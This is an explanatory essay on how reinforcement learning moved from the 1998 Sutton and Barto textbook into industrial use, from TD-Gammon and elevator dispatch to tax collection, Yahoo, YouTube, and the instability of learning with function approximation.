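A game can be worth several points, because some wins count double and players may raise the stakes. The program won 19 games and lost 19 at the World Cup, according to IBM's *The games that helped AI evolve*. That is a small sample for a dice game, but Robertie, a former world champion, also rated the program highly. He estimated that most commercial programs lost well over a point per game against the best humans. He thought version 2.1 would be the favourite against anyone in a long session, because it never got tired. He found only small faults,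 in its endgame and in its decisions about raising the stakes. It made those decisions with a 1970s formula that Tesauro had added after training.

Top players also changed how they played because of TD-Gammon. For about 30 years, nearly all experts had played an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 by slotting, which leaves a piece exposed in the hope of building a strong position. In 1992 Robertie published an analysis in which TD-Gammon played out the alternatives thousands of times, and slotting came out worse than moving one of the rear pieces. A few players tried the other move and won tournaments with it. By 1995 slotting had almost disappeared from tournament play.

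The result also changed Barto's mind about the speed of reinforcement learning, which had a well-deserved reputation for being slow compared with supervised learning. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, and he and his colleagues estimated that dynamic programming would need more than 1,000 years for a single sweep through them on the fastest computers of the day. TD-Gammon worked only on positions that came up in its games, and it needed about a million games.

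IBM turned the program into a product. OS2World, a site for users of IBM's operating system OS/2, lists a version from May 1995 with IBM's description of a game that "actually taught itself to play". That autumn, British customers could buy it on a £22 disc with seven other titles, according to Savio's *Classic Games Pack for IBM OS/2 Warp Announced in the UK* (1995). *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) says that IBM kept the trained weights as a trade secret, and mentions commercial copies by others. *Programming backgammon using self-teaching neural nets* (2002) reported that at least two other programs of this type appeared to be superhuman. So reinforcement learning was in a consumer product three years before the textbook came out, although only in a game.

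### What Samuel's checkers program lacked

Arthur Samuel had tried much the same thing at IBM four decades earlier. He wrote his first checkers program in 1952, finished a learning version in 1955 and showed it on television the following year. The program looked several moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a weighted sum of features. After each side had moved, it adjusted the weights to bring the earlier position's score closer to the score given by a search from the later position. Good amateurs found the 1959 version "tricky but beatable". In 1962 the program beat Robert Nealey, who called himself a checkers master, but its later record against people was mixed.

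Sutton and Barto thought Samuel's method might have been missing an essential part. A value function has to be consistent from one position to the next, and it also has to reflect who actually wins. TD-Gammon's values were tied to winning because each game ended with a reward. Samuel used no rewards and gave no special treatment to final positions, so a program that scored every position at, say, 7 would have satisfied his rule perfectly but been useless for choosing moves. Samuel saw this danger and tried to prevent it by giving a large fixed weight to the number of pieces each side had, but the other weights could still cancel it out.

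Samuel's program sometimes got worse during long sessions of self-play. When he set its largest weight back to zero, the program improved again. He believed this got it out of a dead end in its search for good weights. Sutton and Barto suggested that the program might instead have been escaping scores that were consistent but had little to do with winning.

### Elevators

Robert Crites, a doctoral student of Barto's, wanted to know whether the approach would work outside games. In *Improving Elevator Performance Using Reinforcement Learning*, he and Barto simulated a ten-storey building with four elevators during the evening rush, when most people are heading for the lobby. The system has more than 10²² states, even with the continuous quantities rounded. It is also harder than backgammon in one respect, because the destinations of the people waiting on each floor are unknown.

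Each elevator had its own Q-learning agent, and all four received the same penalty, the sum of the squared waiting times of everyone still waiting. Squaring made one very long wait count more than several short ones. The shared penalty was a noisy signal because an agent could choose well and still receive a large penalty for the other three agents' mistakes. Decisions came at irregular intervals, so the discount depended on the time since the last one.

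Crites and Barto made the problem much simpler by writing rules by hand. An elevator had to stop where its passengers wanted to get off and finish its trips in one direction before turning round, as passengers expect. The researchers added three more rules from their own knowledge. An elevator could not stop where nobody wanted to get on or off, could not pick people up where another elevator was already standing, and had to go up if it had a choice, because evening traffic tends to pull all the elevators to the bottom. The only decision left was whether to stop for waiting passengers or carry on.

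The network had 47 inputs, 20 hidden units and two outputs, one for the value of stopping and one for the value of continuing. Eighteen inputs showed which down buttons people had pressed and how long ago. Another 16 gave the elevator's own position and direction, and ten showed where the other elevators were or would soon be. One input was on when the elevator was at the highest floor with someone waiting, another was on when it was at the floor with the longest wait, and the last was a constant. Crites and Barto arrived at this list "after considerable experimentation", and the textbook calls the choice of inputs critical.

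Training took 60,000 hours of simulated time, which a workstation running 100 million instructions per second completed in four days. A real building with one evening rush hour a day would take more than 160 years to provide as much practice.

Crites and Barto tested a version in which the agents shared one network and another in which each had its own. They compared both with eight other dispatchers, including these three:

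| Dispatcher | Average wait, downward traffic only | Waits over 60 seconds | Average wait with added upward traffic | Waits over 60 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SECTOR, similar to many real systems | 21.4 s | 1.12% | 30.3 s | 13.50% |
| FIM, a research method | 16.0 s | 0.11% | 20.8 s | 3.10% |
| ESA, a research method | 15.1 s | 0.25% | 20.1 s | 3.12% |
| Q-learning, shared network | 14.8 s | 0.09% | 18.6 s | 2.49% |
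| Q-learning, separate networks | 14.7 s | 0.07% | 18.8 s | 2.40% |

The learned dispatchers cut the average wait by about 31% compared with SECTOR, but by less than 3% compared with ESA. ESA used the number of people waiting on each floor, which a real elevator system does not have, and both research methods needed so much computing during operation that they would have been hard to install. The learned dispatchers also coped well with upward traffic, although they had trained without it. But in a test with less upward traffic, 0.50% of passengers waited more than a minute under FIM, compared with at least 1.40% under Q-learning.

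It is less clear whether Crites and Barto's agents would have beaten the best commercial elevator systems, because manufacturers kept their methods secret. Q-learning could have been used in a real building without passenger counts, because Crites and Barto also trained agents on a penalty estimated from the buttons alone. According to their paper, this worked slightly better than using the true waiting times; according to the textbook, it was nearly as good.

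No elevator company ever tried the system. Barto says that Crites took a job "doing something completely different" as soon as he had his doctorate, so the two never worked with a manufacturer. That explains why the project stopped, but leaves open whether a manufacturer would have been interested. Programmers outside the universities could have heard of the work, because in 1997 the magazine Dr. Dobb's ran *Agents and Reinforcement Learning*, an introduction to the subject that used the elevator problem as an example.

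### Mobile phone channels

A mobile phone network divides its territory into cells and its bandwidth into channels. Two calls can share a channel only if their cells are far enough apart. Suppose there are three cells in a row and two channels, and neighbouring cells can't use the same channel. If the left cell has a call on channel 1 and the right cell has a call on channel 2, the middle cell can't carry any calls. If both outer calls use channel 1, the middle cell can use channel 2.

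In *Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Channel Allocation in Cellular Telephone Systems*, Singh and Bertsekas applied temporal-difference learning to a simulated network of 49 cells and 70 channels, which by their rough count had 70⁴⁹ possible configurations. The reward at any moment was the number of calls in progress. When a new call came in, the program picked the free channel that would produce the configuration with the highest value. When someone hung up, it considered moving another call in the same cell to the freed channel.

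The value function was a weighted sum of two kinds of hand-made features. One gave the number of channels still available in each cell. The other gave, for each cell and channel, how often nearby cells were using that channel. With 49 cells and 70 channels, this made 3,479 features. Singh and Bertsekas also tried nonlinear neural networks, which in some cases did slightly better but took far longer to train. They preferred the linear version, partly because each cell could then make its decisions from local information.

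They compared the learned policy with fixed assignment, which most networks used and which gives each cell a permanent set of channels. They also compared it with BDCL, the best method they could find in the literature, in which cells borrow channels from their neighbours. The learned policy turned away far fewer callers than fixed assignment and somewhat fewer than BDCL. Its lead shrank as traffic grew, because allocation makes little difference when the whole network is full. The smaller lead mattered little in practice, since companies built networks with enough capacity that they rarely turned away more than 10% of calls. BDCL also had a practical weakness, because one caller hanging up could set off a chain of channel changes in distant cells.

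The channel allocation program was probably the easiest of the three industrial programs to imagine in service. It learned quickly while the simulated network was running, and it adapted to uneven traffic better than competing methods. In a separate simulation of the same size, Junhong Nie and Simon Haykin's learned policy performed as well as one of the best known allocation methods and needed much less computing during operation. Neither study went beyond simulation. Singh put a demonstration online, *Dynamic Channel Allocation in Cellular Telephones*, which he had made while working at the company Harlequin.

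### Space shuttle cargo

Before a shuttle flight, NASA had to install and test the cargo. A typical scheduling problem covered two to six missions with 34 to 164 tasks each, and the tasks competed for technicians, inspectors and equipment. The difficulty was finding a short schedule, since schedules without conflicts were fairly easy to find. NASA used a program that started with a schedule that put the tasks in a valid order but ignored the limits on staff and equipment. The program then repaired the conflicts one by one, partly at random.

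Wei Zhang and Thomas Dietterich, who later wrote the textbook's foreword, wanted a program that would learn which repairs to make to a schedule, so that nobody would have to design special rules for every new scheduling problem. In their system, a state was a complete schedule and an action was a repair, such as moving a task or taking staff from a different pool. There were usually about 20 repairs to choose from. Each repair that left a conflict brought a small penalty, and the final reward depended on how short the finished schedule was. Because some problems are harder than others, Zhang and Dietterich devised a formula to make schedule lengths comparable across problems.

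They also had to choose the neural network's inputs. They studied small problems and found, for instance, that only four pools of staff and equipment tended to cause trouble. They settled on 20 hand-made features. To speed up learning, the program replayed its best attempt so far after every four attempts, trained on solutions from an existing scheduler and checked whether it was stuck in a loop. Sutton and Barto could not tell which of these tricks were essential. A second version used a more complicated network borrowed from speech recognition, with 1,123 weights.

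Zhang and Dietterich created 100 artificial scheduling problems, some for training and others for testing. After roughly 10,000 practice runs, their programs needed far fewer repairs than NASA's method to reach schedules of the same quality. A network borrowed from speech recognition was slow to run, so a simpler one offered the best balance of schedule quality and computing time. Sutton and Barto concluded that the results did not "unequivocally establish the utility" of reinforcement learning for such problems, and they reported no use of the system at NASA.

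### The limits of the 1998 applications

All three groups trained and tested their programs on a computer. The textbook's remaining case study, a two-part robot that learned to swing itself up like a gymnast on a high bar, was also a simulation. In 1995, Tesauro had written that reinforcement learning had had "few practical successes" with large real-world problems, and had recommended that researchers begin with problems they could simulate almost completely. He warned that outside games, researchers might not be able to simulate everything. A program learning to trade shares, for instance, would have only a fixed amount of market history to learn from.

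Some industries had good simulators. Elevator engineers already used them to design dispatchers, and Crites got his simulator from a research group that worked on conventional methods. Barto tried to write down the transition probabilities for the elevator system, which the theory of Markov decision processes requires, but could not because they depended on too many interacting parts. The learning program only needed the simulator to produce one event after another.

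The larger difficulty was how much expert work each application took. Only the first version of TD-Gammon did well with a plain description of the problem. The other systems relied on features that researchers had found by experimenting, and the features found for elevators were of no use for a phone network. In the chapter before the case studies, Sutton and Barto wrote that researchers understood fairly well how to make do with a given description of the state, but that constructing a better one was "unclear and wide open".

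Sutton and Barto were still optimistic. They expected many new applications in communications "in the near future", and thought that projects like the shuttle scheduler would become more routine with experience. Pollack and Blair, writing the same year, were less impressed. They called TD-Gammon a milestone that "stands alone", and cited the elevator and shuttle studies as examples of the "limited success" of reinforcement learning elsewhere.

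## Was there really a delay, and how long was it?

The delay is most reasonably measured as about ten years from the book's publication to the first documented uses in large organisations, or nearly 25 years to routine use across an industry, in the training of language models. There was no delay if any commercial product counts, because IBM was selling a backgammon program based on temporal-difference learning three years before the textbook came out. Industry has yet to adopt some of the book's other methods, so the delay is still going on if all of them have to be in use.

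The start date is open to argument because the book collected ideas that were already up to 17 years old. The end date is also open to argument because "adoption" can mean one product, one organisation relying on the method, or a whole industry using it routinely. In the table below, "deployment" means the earliest use in a running product or operation that has been described in print. Companies keep much of this work secret, so the true dates may be earlier. "Routine use" means that many competing organisations treat the method as a normal tool, which is a matter of judgement.

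| Idea | First published | First documented deployment | Years | Routine use across an industry | Years from publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contextual bandits | 1981, as "associative search" | Yahoo's front page, by 2008 | 27 | Personalised websites, by 2022 | At most 41 |
| Temporal-difference learning | 1988, as a general method | IBM's backgammon program, 1995 | 7 | Backgammon software, by 2002 | 14 |
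| Q-learning | 1989 | New York tax collection, 2009 | 20 | Not yet | 37 so far |
| Policy gradients | 1992, REINFORCE | YouTube, by 2019 | 27 | Training of language models, about 2022 | 30 |
| Q-learning with deep networks | 2013 | Alibaba's advertising auctions, by 2018 | 5 | Not yet | 13 so far |

If policy gradients are counted from the 1999 theorem instead of REINFORCE, the delays are 20 and 23 years. Q-learning is an even clearer example of how much the starting point matters. It took 20 years to reach a documented deployment, but the deep Q-network, which combines Q-learning with a many-layered neural network, took only about five. The table omits options and reward shaping because their industrial use is hard to date.

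### Tax debts in New York

New York State's tax department collects over $1 billion a year in overdue taxes from people and firms. Its staff can write, phone, visit, or take money from a debtor's bank account (a levy). Before a levy, the law requires them to file a warrant, which is a lien on the debtor's property. A warrant may bring in nothing by itself but still be worth filing because it allows a levy later, which is the kind of problem value functions are designed for.

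The department used to handle every case with a phone call, then a warrant, then a levy. In 2005 it began talking to IBM about a better system, which went live in December 2009. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2010) describe the system in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. A state consists of about 200 facts about a debtor, such as the balance owed, recent payments and the number of open warrants. There are 11 actions, including doing nothing, and the reward is the money collected. About 300 legal and business rules determine which actions the department may take in each case.

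The learning method is a relative of Q-learning called advantage updating, which Leemon Baird had published in 1994. It measures how much worse an action is than the best one available, per unit of time:

A(s,a) = [ Q(s,a) − maxₐ′ Q(s,a′) ] / Δt

Δt is the time until the next decision, which varies a lot in debt collection. Suppose a warrant would eventually bring in $500 and a letter $400, and the next decision comes in ten days. The letter's advantage is then −$10 a day.

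Ordinary Q-learning assumes that the agent can always take the best action. The tax department could not, because its staff hours were limited and a phone call takes 0.14 hours and a field visit 0.625. Abe and colleagues therefore replaced the step that picks the highest-valued action with a linear program, a standard method for dividing up limited resources. It distributes the actions over all the debtors at once, within the available hours. The system first estimates what each action brings in immediately and distributes the actions accordingly. It then adds the value of the situations that follow and repeats the process, looking one step further ahead each time.

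The system learned off-policy from about a million records of past cases, so it did not experiment on taxpayers. It recommended 5,103 warrants for a group of debtors who had no warrant yet but had at least one source of money that the state could later seize, which suggests that it had learned to look ahead.

The department collected $83 million more in 2010 than in 2009, an increase of 8%. Miller, Weatherwax and colleagues (2012), in *Tax Collections Optimization for New York State*, credited the system with $40–50 million of this, because revenue normally grew by 2–4% a year. Subtracting that normal growth leaves $43–63 million, so their estimate was cautious. Staff filed 9% fewer warrants and made 3% fewer levies, but each warrant brought in 22% more and each levy 11% more.

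The comparison has no control group, and its authors worked for the tax department and IBM. The economy was also recovering in 2010. But 2009 had been an unusually good year, the department was short of staff for much of 2010, and it had forecast growth of only 3%. Better case selection would explain the higher yield per warrant, though filing fewer warrants could also raise the average. IBM had put about $5 million into the research and the state about $4 million into the project, so even a fraction of the claimed benefit would have covered the cost.

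The system used reinforcement learning as the textbook defines it, and Miller and colleagues cited the 1998 book and Watkins's thesis. The system handled more than 30,000 automated actions and 8,000 pieces of staff work a week.

### Practice in a simulator: Schneider National and Watson

Schneider National, one of the three largest truckload carriers in the United States, had over 6,000 long-haul drivers who were often away from home for two weeks or more. Many quit, and yearly turnover at most such carriers was 100% or higher. The company wanted to know where to hire drivers and whether it could promise them time at home, so it commissioned a simulation from a laboratory at Princeton University.

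*Approximate Dynamic Programming Captures Fleet Operations for Schneider National* (Simão, George and colleagues, 2010) describes the resulting program, which simulates a month of dispatching. At each point it matches drivers with loads to maximize immediate profit plus the estimated value of having each driver at the load's destination. If one load pays $300 less than another but ends in a place where the driver is worth $500 more, perhaps because it is near his home, the program picks the load that pays less. In the first simulated month all these values are zero, so only immediate profit counts. After each simulation the program corrects the values based on what happened and simulates the month again.

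The difficulty was scale. The program describes each driver by fifteen attributes, including location, home, hours worked and days since the last visit home. Hardly any two drivers are alike, so it has to estimate the value of a driver with a new combination of attributes from the values of similar drivers. A single round of assignments can involve 60,000 variables, and Simão and colleagues thought the reinforcement learning literature had largely ignored problems of that size. Their solution drew on three doctoral dissertations.

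To check the values, they added ten drivers of one type to the simulation and measured the effect on profit. The learned value fell within the margin of error for 18 of the 20 types they checked. Schneider then used the program to test its plans. Management had approved a scheme to give drivers more time at home, but the simulation showed that it would cost $30 million a year. An alternative offered 93% of the flexibility for $6 million. The company also estimated that hiring drivers in better locations raised its profit by $5 million a year.

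According to INFORMS's *Schneider National Runs With Analytics* (2010), the program had been in use for two years, so it was introduced in about 2008. It simulated the company's dispatchers and never dispatched real trucks. The 2009 technical paper, *An Approximate Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Large-Scale Fleet Management*, explains that the aim was to match the company's operating statistics, not to find a better solution. The value functions were used to make the simulated dispatchers plan as far ahead as the real ones. Schneider was therefore an early industrial user of the algorithms, but it is not an example of a company using a learned policy to run its operations.

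Watson, the IBM computer that beat two champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, did act on what it had learned. Gerald Tesauro, who had built TD-Gammon, and his colleagues trained a neural network on simulated games to estimate Watson's chance of winning from the scores and the clues left. Watson used it for the Daily Doubles, clues on which a single player bets before answering. If p is the chance of a correct answer and V the estimated chance of winning, the value of a bet is

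p × V(score + bet) + (1 − p) × V(score − bet)

and Watson compared the possible bets this way, with an adjustment to limit risk. In the second edition of their textbook, Sutton and Barto report that the learned values raised Watson's win rate in simulation from 61% to 64%, and to 67% when it also estimated its accuracy in the category at hand. The method was close to TD-Gammon's, but a televised match is a demonstration rather than industrial use.

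### News articles at Yahoo

Yahoo's front page had a panel with four news articles, which editors used to choose by hand. *Online Models for Content Optimization*, by Agarwal, Chen and colleagues, reported that by 2008 a program was choosing them for several hundred million visits a day. Editors still supplied a pool of 16 articles, each of which lasted only six to eight hours. The program showed articles in rotation to a small random share of visitors and used their clicks to update its estimate of each article's click rate every five minutes. Most other visitors saw the article with the highest estimate. This is almost exactly the ε-greedy exploration described in the textbook's second chapter.

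In a month of tests on live traffic, the program clearly beat the editors. Agarwal (2011) quoted Yahoo's chief executive, Carol Bartz, as saying at the end of 2009 that click rates in the panel had more than doubled. She credited the combination of the technology and the editors' expertise.

Agarwal and colleagues also tested versions that used the visitor's age, sex and other features. These predicted clicks better but did not increase them, mainly because the 16 articles were too similar for personal taste to matter much.

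In *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2010) treated the personalised version as a contextual bandit problem, like the slot machine whose display changes colour. Given a visitor and the available articles, the program picks one article and receives a reward of 1 for a click or 0 for none. It gets no data on whether the visitor would have clicked on another article. Since its choice does not affect who visits next, it does not need to plan ahead or work out which of many earlier actions earned a reward.

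Their algorithm, LinUCB, gives each article a the score

score = xᵀθₐ + α √(xᵀAₐ⁻¹x)

Here x describes the visitor and θₐ contains the weights learned for the article, so the first term is the estimated chance of a click. The second term measures how uncertain that estimate is. The matrix Aₐ grows each time the program shows the article, which makes the uncertainty smaller for similar visitors. The constant α sets how much uncertainty counts. Suppose one article has an estimate of 5% and an uncertainty term of 1%, and a newer one has 4% and 3%. The program shows the newer one because its total is 7%, compared with 6% for the other. If few people click, its score soon drops. The program therefore explores articles that might turn out to be good, whereas ε-greedy picks articles at random when it explores.

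Li and colleagues tested this without changing the website. Yahoo had a log of visits in which it had picked the article at random. They kept only the visits where LinUCB would have picked the same article, because those were the only ones where they knew the outcome of LinUCB's choice. With 16 articles, that is about one visit in 16. The log had 36 million visits from one week in May 2009, so enough were left for the test.

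LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than an ε-greedy program that ignored who the visitor was. Much of the gain came from knowing something about the visitor, because a simpler method that sorted people into five groups and learned separately for each got 11.6% more. LinUCB's advantage was greater when data were scarce. With 1% of the data, a version that shared information between articles did 20.1% better than ε-greedy. All these figures come from replaying the log, so they are evidence that the algorithm would have worked on the site, but they don't show that it was used there.

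Bandits later became an ordinary tool. In the survey *Reinforcement Learning in Practice* (2022), Yuxi Li, who was not involved in the Yahoo work, called contextual bandits "mature" and widely applicable. By then Microsoft was selling a bandit-based service called Personalizer and using it in Windows and Xbox. Li was more guarded about the full problem, writing that reinforcement learning "starts to appear in production systems".

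### Large internet companies, from 2018

The best documented later uses are in advertising and recommendations. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) reviews several of them in detail.

Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google reported in 2019 that YouTube used REINFORCE to help choose which videos to recommend. The policy picked from a catalogue of about a million videos and was one of several programs that proposed candidates. Another program ranked the candidates and built the page. The policy learned from the choices of other recommenders, because testing its own choices freely would have meant showing them to real users. Each update was multiplied by the ratio of the policy's probability of picking the video to the other recommenders' probability of picking it. Without this correction, the policy would have favoured videos simply because YouTube had already shown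 them a lot.

REINFORCE also assumes a single choice, while YouTube shows a whole set of videos. Chen and colleagues therefore multiplied each update by

K(1 − π)^(K−1)

where π is the policy's probability of picking the video and K is the number of picks. With K at 16, as on YouTube, the factor is about 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1% and almost zero for one with 50%. A video that is nearly certain to appear gets no further push, which leaves room for others.

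This second correction raised viewing time by 0.85% over the previous version, which is a lot of hours on YouTube. The test did not show whether planning ahead contributed to the increase, because Chen and colleagues never compared the policy with one that ignored later rewards.

Facebook had a clearer reason to look ahead. Its program decided whether to send someone a notification or drop it, and the earlier supervised system could not account for benefits that came long after the message. The new system was a deep Q-network that was rewarded for activity and penalized for each message. At first it performed as well as the old system, and it improved as it learned from its own decisions. Facebook's engineers also built a tool to check whether a problem needed reinforcement learning. For example, if the present situation does not help predict the next one, a supervised method will work just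 as well.

At Alibaba, a deep Q-network adjusted advertisers' bids once an hour. In a test with ten advertisers who did not compete with each other, purchases per unit of cost rose by 35%. With a thousand competing advertisers, the gain fell to 6% because the programs were bidding against one another. Giving each program an additional reward for the whole group's results raised the gain to 13%.

Meta, Facebook's parent company, was more cautious. It used reinforcement learning to tune a couple of dozen numbers in an existing bidding formula, then discarded the neural networks and kept the tuned numbers. Two live tests, each covering about 50 billion advertisements, found gains of 0.17% and 0.16%. To collect the training data, Meta varied some of its bids at random for two weeks, typically by about 5%, and performance on that traffic fell by half a percent.

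These deployments are real, but there are not many of them. Rawat calls field applications outside games, robots and language models "rare" and says that few are adequately documented. Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues likewise wrote in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) that real-world uptake had been "much slower" than success in simulation. They worked at Google and DeepMind, two of the companies most committed to the field.

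### Reinforcement learning under other names

A search of the industrial record for "reinforcement learning" would miss some early cases. Yahoo's engineers wrote about "online models" and "explore/exploit" schemes. Schneider's program belongs to approximate dynamic programming, a branch of operations research (the mathematics of running organisations). Simão and colleagues called reinforcement learning one of its "sister communities", and Miller and colleagues treated the two terms as synonyms.

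Two winners of the Wagner Prize show how the labels changed. INFORMS, the main professional society for operations research, gave the prize to the Schneider team in 2009 and to the ride-hailing company Didi in 2019 for a system that matches drivers with passengers. Both programs assign drivers to jobs partly based on where the drivers will end up, but Didi's counts as reinforcement learning in Yuxi Li's survey.

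Reinforcement learning can also be defined too broadly. In 1992 General Electric described how it used a Markov decision process to manage overdue consumer credit, a forerunner of the New York project. Its analysts used dynamic programming, fixing the states in advance and estimating the transition probabilities before looking for the best policy. If that counts as reinforcement learning, the delay disappears, but only because the term now covers methods that Sutton and Barto were trying to get beyond.

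Google's data centres are another doubtful case. In 2016 DeepMind announced that machine learning had cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The engineers, Richard Evans and Jim Gao, had used supervised learning to train neural networks on past sensor readings. The networks predicted energy efficiency, temperature and pressure, and these predictions were used to recommend settings. People often cite this as a success for reinforcement learning, but only a later project used it. Jerry Luo and colleagues reported in 2022 that the later project had saved 9% and 13% of cooling energy in live tests at two commercial sites.

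A useful test of industry adoption is whether a program learned values or a policy from experience, took later rewards into account, and made decisions in a running operation.

| Case | Learned from experience? | Considered later rewards? | Made live decisions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schneider National, about 2008 | Yes, simulated | Yes | No, planning only |
| Yahoo, by 2008 | Yes, live clicks | No | Yes |
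| New York State, 2009 | Yes, past cases | Yes | Yes |
| Watson, 2011 | Yes, simulated | Yes | Yes, in a match |
| Google's data centres, 2016 | Only to make predictions | About an hour ahead | Yes, as recommendations |
| YouTube, by 2019 | Yes, past choices | Yes, benefit untested | Yes |

Of the early industrial cases, only New York clearly meets all three criteria. Including work done under other names therefore moves the first serious uses from the late 2010s to the late 2000s. It changes the date of routine use much less, because the early cases were isolated projects that had taken years of specialist work.

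### Is such a delay unusual?

Other technologies have taken as long. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David studied how American factories adopted electric motors. The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories. Their share took roughly another 20 years to reach half.

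David attributed the delay to factories built for steam, where an electric motor was of limited use. A steam engine drove all the machines through long shafts and belts, and owners at first just replaced it with an electric motor. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Factories could then have lighter buildings, and managers could arrange the machines to suit the work. But this meant redesigning the factory, and owners had little reason to scrap old factories that still made money.

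His 40 years run from the first commercial power supply to the point when motors provided half of an industry's power. The nearest equivalent for reinforcement learning is the 27 years from IBM's backgammon program in 1995 to routine use in language models. That is shorter than the delay for motors, but the endpoint is also less demanding, since the methods are nowhere near handling half of industrial decision-making. The New York and Schneider projects suggest why the methods did not spread faster, even though software costs almost nothing to copy. Each organisation had to describe its own problem, collect its own data and rebuild its procedures around the result, and it could not copy any of that from another company.

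Alexander Wissner-Gross, a computer scientist, made a comparison within AI itself. In *Datasets Over Algorithms* (2016), he listed six breakthroughs and worked out how old the main algorithm and the main dataset were at the time:

| Breakthrough | Age of the algorithm | Age of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition, 1994 | 10 years | 3 years |
| Deep Blue's chess victory, 1997 | 14 years | 6 years |
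| Google's machine translation, 2005 | 17 years | Under 1 year |
| Watson, 2011 | 20 years | 1 year |
| GoogLeNet's image recognition, 2014 | 25 years | 4 years |
| DeepMind's Atari player, 2015 | 23 years | 2 years |

The algorithms were 18 years old on average, and the datasets were less than three years old. Wissner-Gross suggested that data might be what holds AI back. The 18-year figure is more useful here because it makes the age of reinforcement learning's algorithms look ordinary.

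Six hand-picked cases are weak evidence, though. All of them are successes, so the list leaves out old algorithms that had a good dataset and still failed. Each breakthrough also combined many ingredients, and the measured delay depends on which one counts as the main algorithm. Deep Blue relied on specially built chips, which the list omits. For the Atari player, Wissner-Gross dated Q-learning to 1992, when Watkins and Peter Dayan published a proof that it converges. Counting from Watkins's 1989 thesis would make the delay 26 years, and counting from the 2013 deep Q-network would make it two. Datasets may also be recent at the time of a breakthrough because researchers often build them for a problem they already think they can solve.

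The six cases also end with a demonstration, which can come long before an industry adopts a method. By that standard reinforcement learning was quick, since TD-Gammon reached expert level within about four years of Sutton's 1988 paper, and the slow part came afterwards. Supervised learning had long waits too. GoogLeNet was a convolutional network, a type of neural network for images that dates from 1989, the same year as Q-learning.

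## Why did learning with neural networks take so long to work?

One common explanation of the delay, that the methods of 1998 could not learn which features of a problem mattered, is partly right. Researchers had to find the right features by hand for elevators, phone networks and shuttle cargo. Neural networks can find features themselves, but training them from rewards was unreliable until DeepMind built the deep Q-network in 2013. However, the most important remedy for this unreliability was published in 1992, and hand-made features later did almost as well as the deep Q-network on the same games.

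Sutton and Barto had called the construction of better representations "unclear and wide open". They saw this difficulty both in problems where part of the state is hidden and in problems too large for a table, but they could only guess whether one solution would work for both.

In principle, a multilayer network can build its own representation as it learns, as the first version of TD-Gammon did from a plain description of the board. But it was hard to get this to work reliably on other problems.

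### How estimates can grow without limit

Learning can become unstable when it combines function approximation, updates based on the learner's own predictions (bootstrapping), and off-policy learning. In their second edition, Sutton and Barto called this combination the "deadly triad" and illustrated the instability with a very small example.

State A leads to state B, and every reward is 0, so both states are really worth 0. The learner uses a formula with a single weight w. It values A at w and B at 2w, so w should be 0. Suppose w starts at 10, the step size is 0.1 and there is no discounting. The learner keeps updating A toward its estimate for B:

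| Update | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | Error | New w |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 11 |
| 2 | 11 | 22 | 11 | 12.1 |
| 3 | 12.1 | 24.2 | 12.1 | 13.31 |

Each update raises the estimate for A, but it raises the estimate for B twice as much, so the error grows. After 100 updates w is about 138,000. With a discount rate γ, the rule is

w ← [1 + α(2γ − 1)] w

so w grows whenever γ is above 0.5. A smaller step size α only slows the growth.

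Removing any one of the three elements prevents this. In a table, A and B would have separate entries, so raising one would not affect the other. Without bootstrapping, the target for A would be the actual return, which is 0. With on-policy learning, the agent would also learn from what happens after B. If B leads straight to the end of the episode and w is 11, the error at B is −22. The estimate for B changes twice as fast as w, so the update is 0.1 × 2 × (−22) = −4.4, and w falls to 6.6. An off-policy learner may never make this correction, because it has to ignore what follows B if it takes an action there that the policy it is learning about would never take.

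Leemon Baird published a complete example in 1995. The version in the textbook's second edition has seven states, eight weights and no rewards. The estimated values of the first six states are 2w₁ + w₈, 2w₂ + w₈ and so on, and the seventh state's is w₇ + 2w₈. The policy always moves to the seventh state, but the learner updates all seven equally often.

If w₇ starts at 10 and the other weights at 1, the seventh state has an estimate of 12 and the others have 3. With a discount rate of 0.99, the target for every state is 11.88. One sweep with a step size of 0.01 raises the six low estimates by about 0.13. It also raises w₈, which all the states share, so the seventh estimate rises by about 0.15. Because the target is 0.99 times the seventh estimate, it rises faster than the low estimates do, and the weights grow to infinity. This happens with any step size, even though setting all the weights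 to 0 would be a perfect solution.

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy showed in 1997 that taking small steps does not cause the instability. In their example, A leads to B as before, but B usually leads back to itself. Each round, the learner chooses the w that best fits all the current targets, rather than adjusting w slightly. Suppose B ends the episode 10% of the time and γ is 0.99. If A and B count equally, w grows by about 11% each round. But an agent following the policy visits B an average of ten times for every visit to A, and with that weighting w shrinks by about 8% each round. Whether learning is stable can therefore depend entirely on how often the learner updates each state.

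The 1998 textbook included both counterexamples and described the problem as "still an open research issue". Q-learning was a particular concern because it learns off-policy, but divergence was much less certain in ordinary use than in the specially constructed counterexamples. Sutton and Barto knew of no case in which Q-learning had diverged while the agent mostly took the actions it rated best, and they wrote the same thing 20 years later.

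In Sutton and Barto's comparisons, methods without bootstrapping usually learned much more slowly. Sarsa learns on-policy, but its guarantees covered only the evaluation of a fixed policy with a linear formula, so they did not extend to neural networks, which are nonlinear.

### Why was TD-Gammon hard to repeat?

TD-Gammon used a neural network and bootstrapping, but it learned on-policy from the games it was playing. This avoided off-policy learning, the third element of the triad, but did not guarantee success with a nonlinear network.

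In *Why did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) noted that TD-Gammon had not led to similar breakthroughs in other applications "or even other games". They suspected that it had succeeded largely because of the nature of backgammon itself. To test this, they trained a similar network without temporal-difference learning or backpropagation. They set all 3,980 weights to zero and added random noise to a copy to make a challenger, which then played the original. If the challenger won at least three games out of four, a threshold they later raised, they moved the original's weights 5% of the way toward the challenger's.

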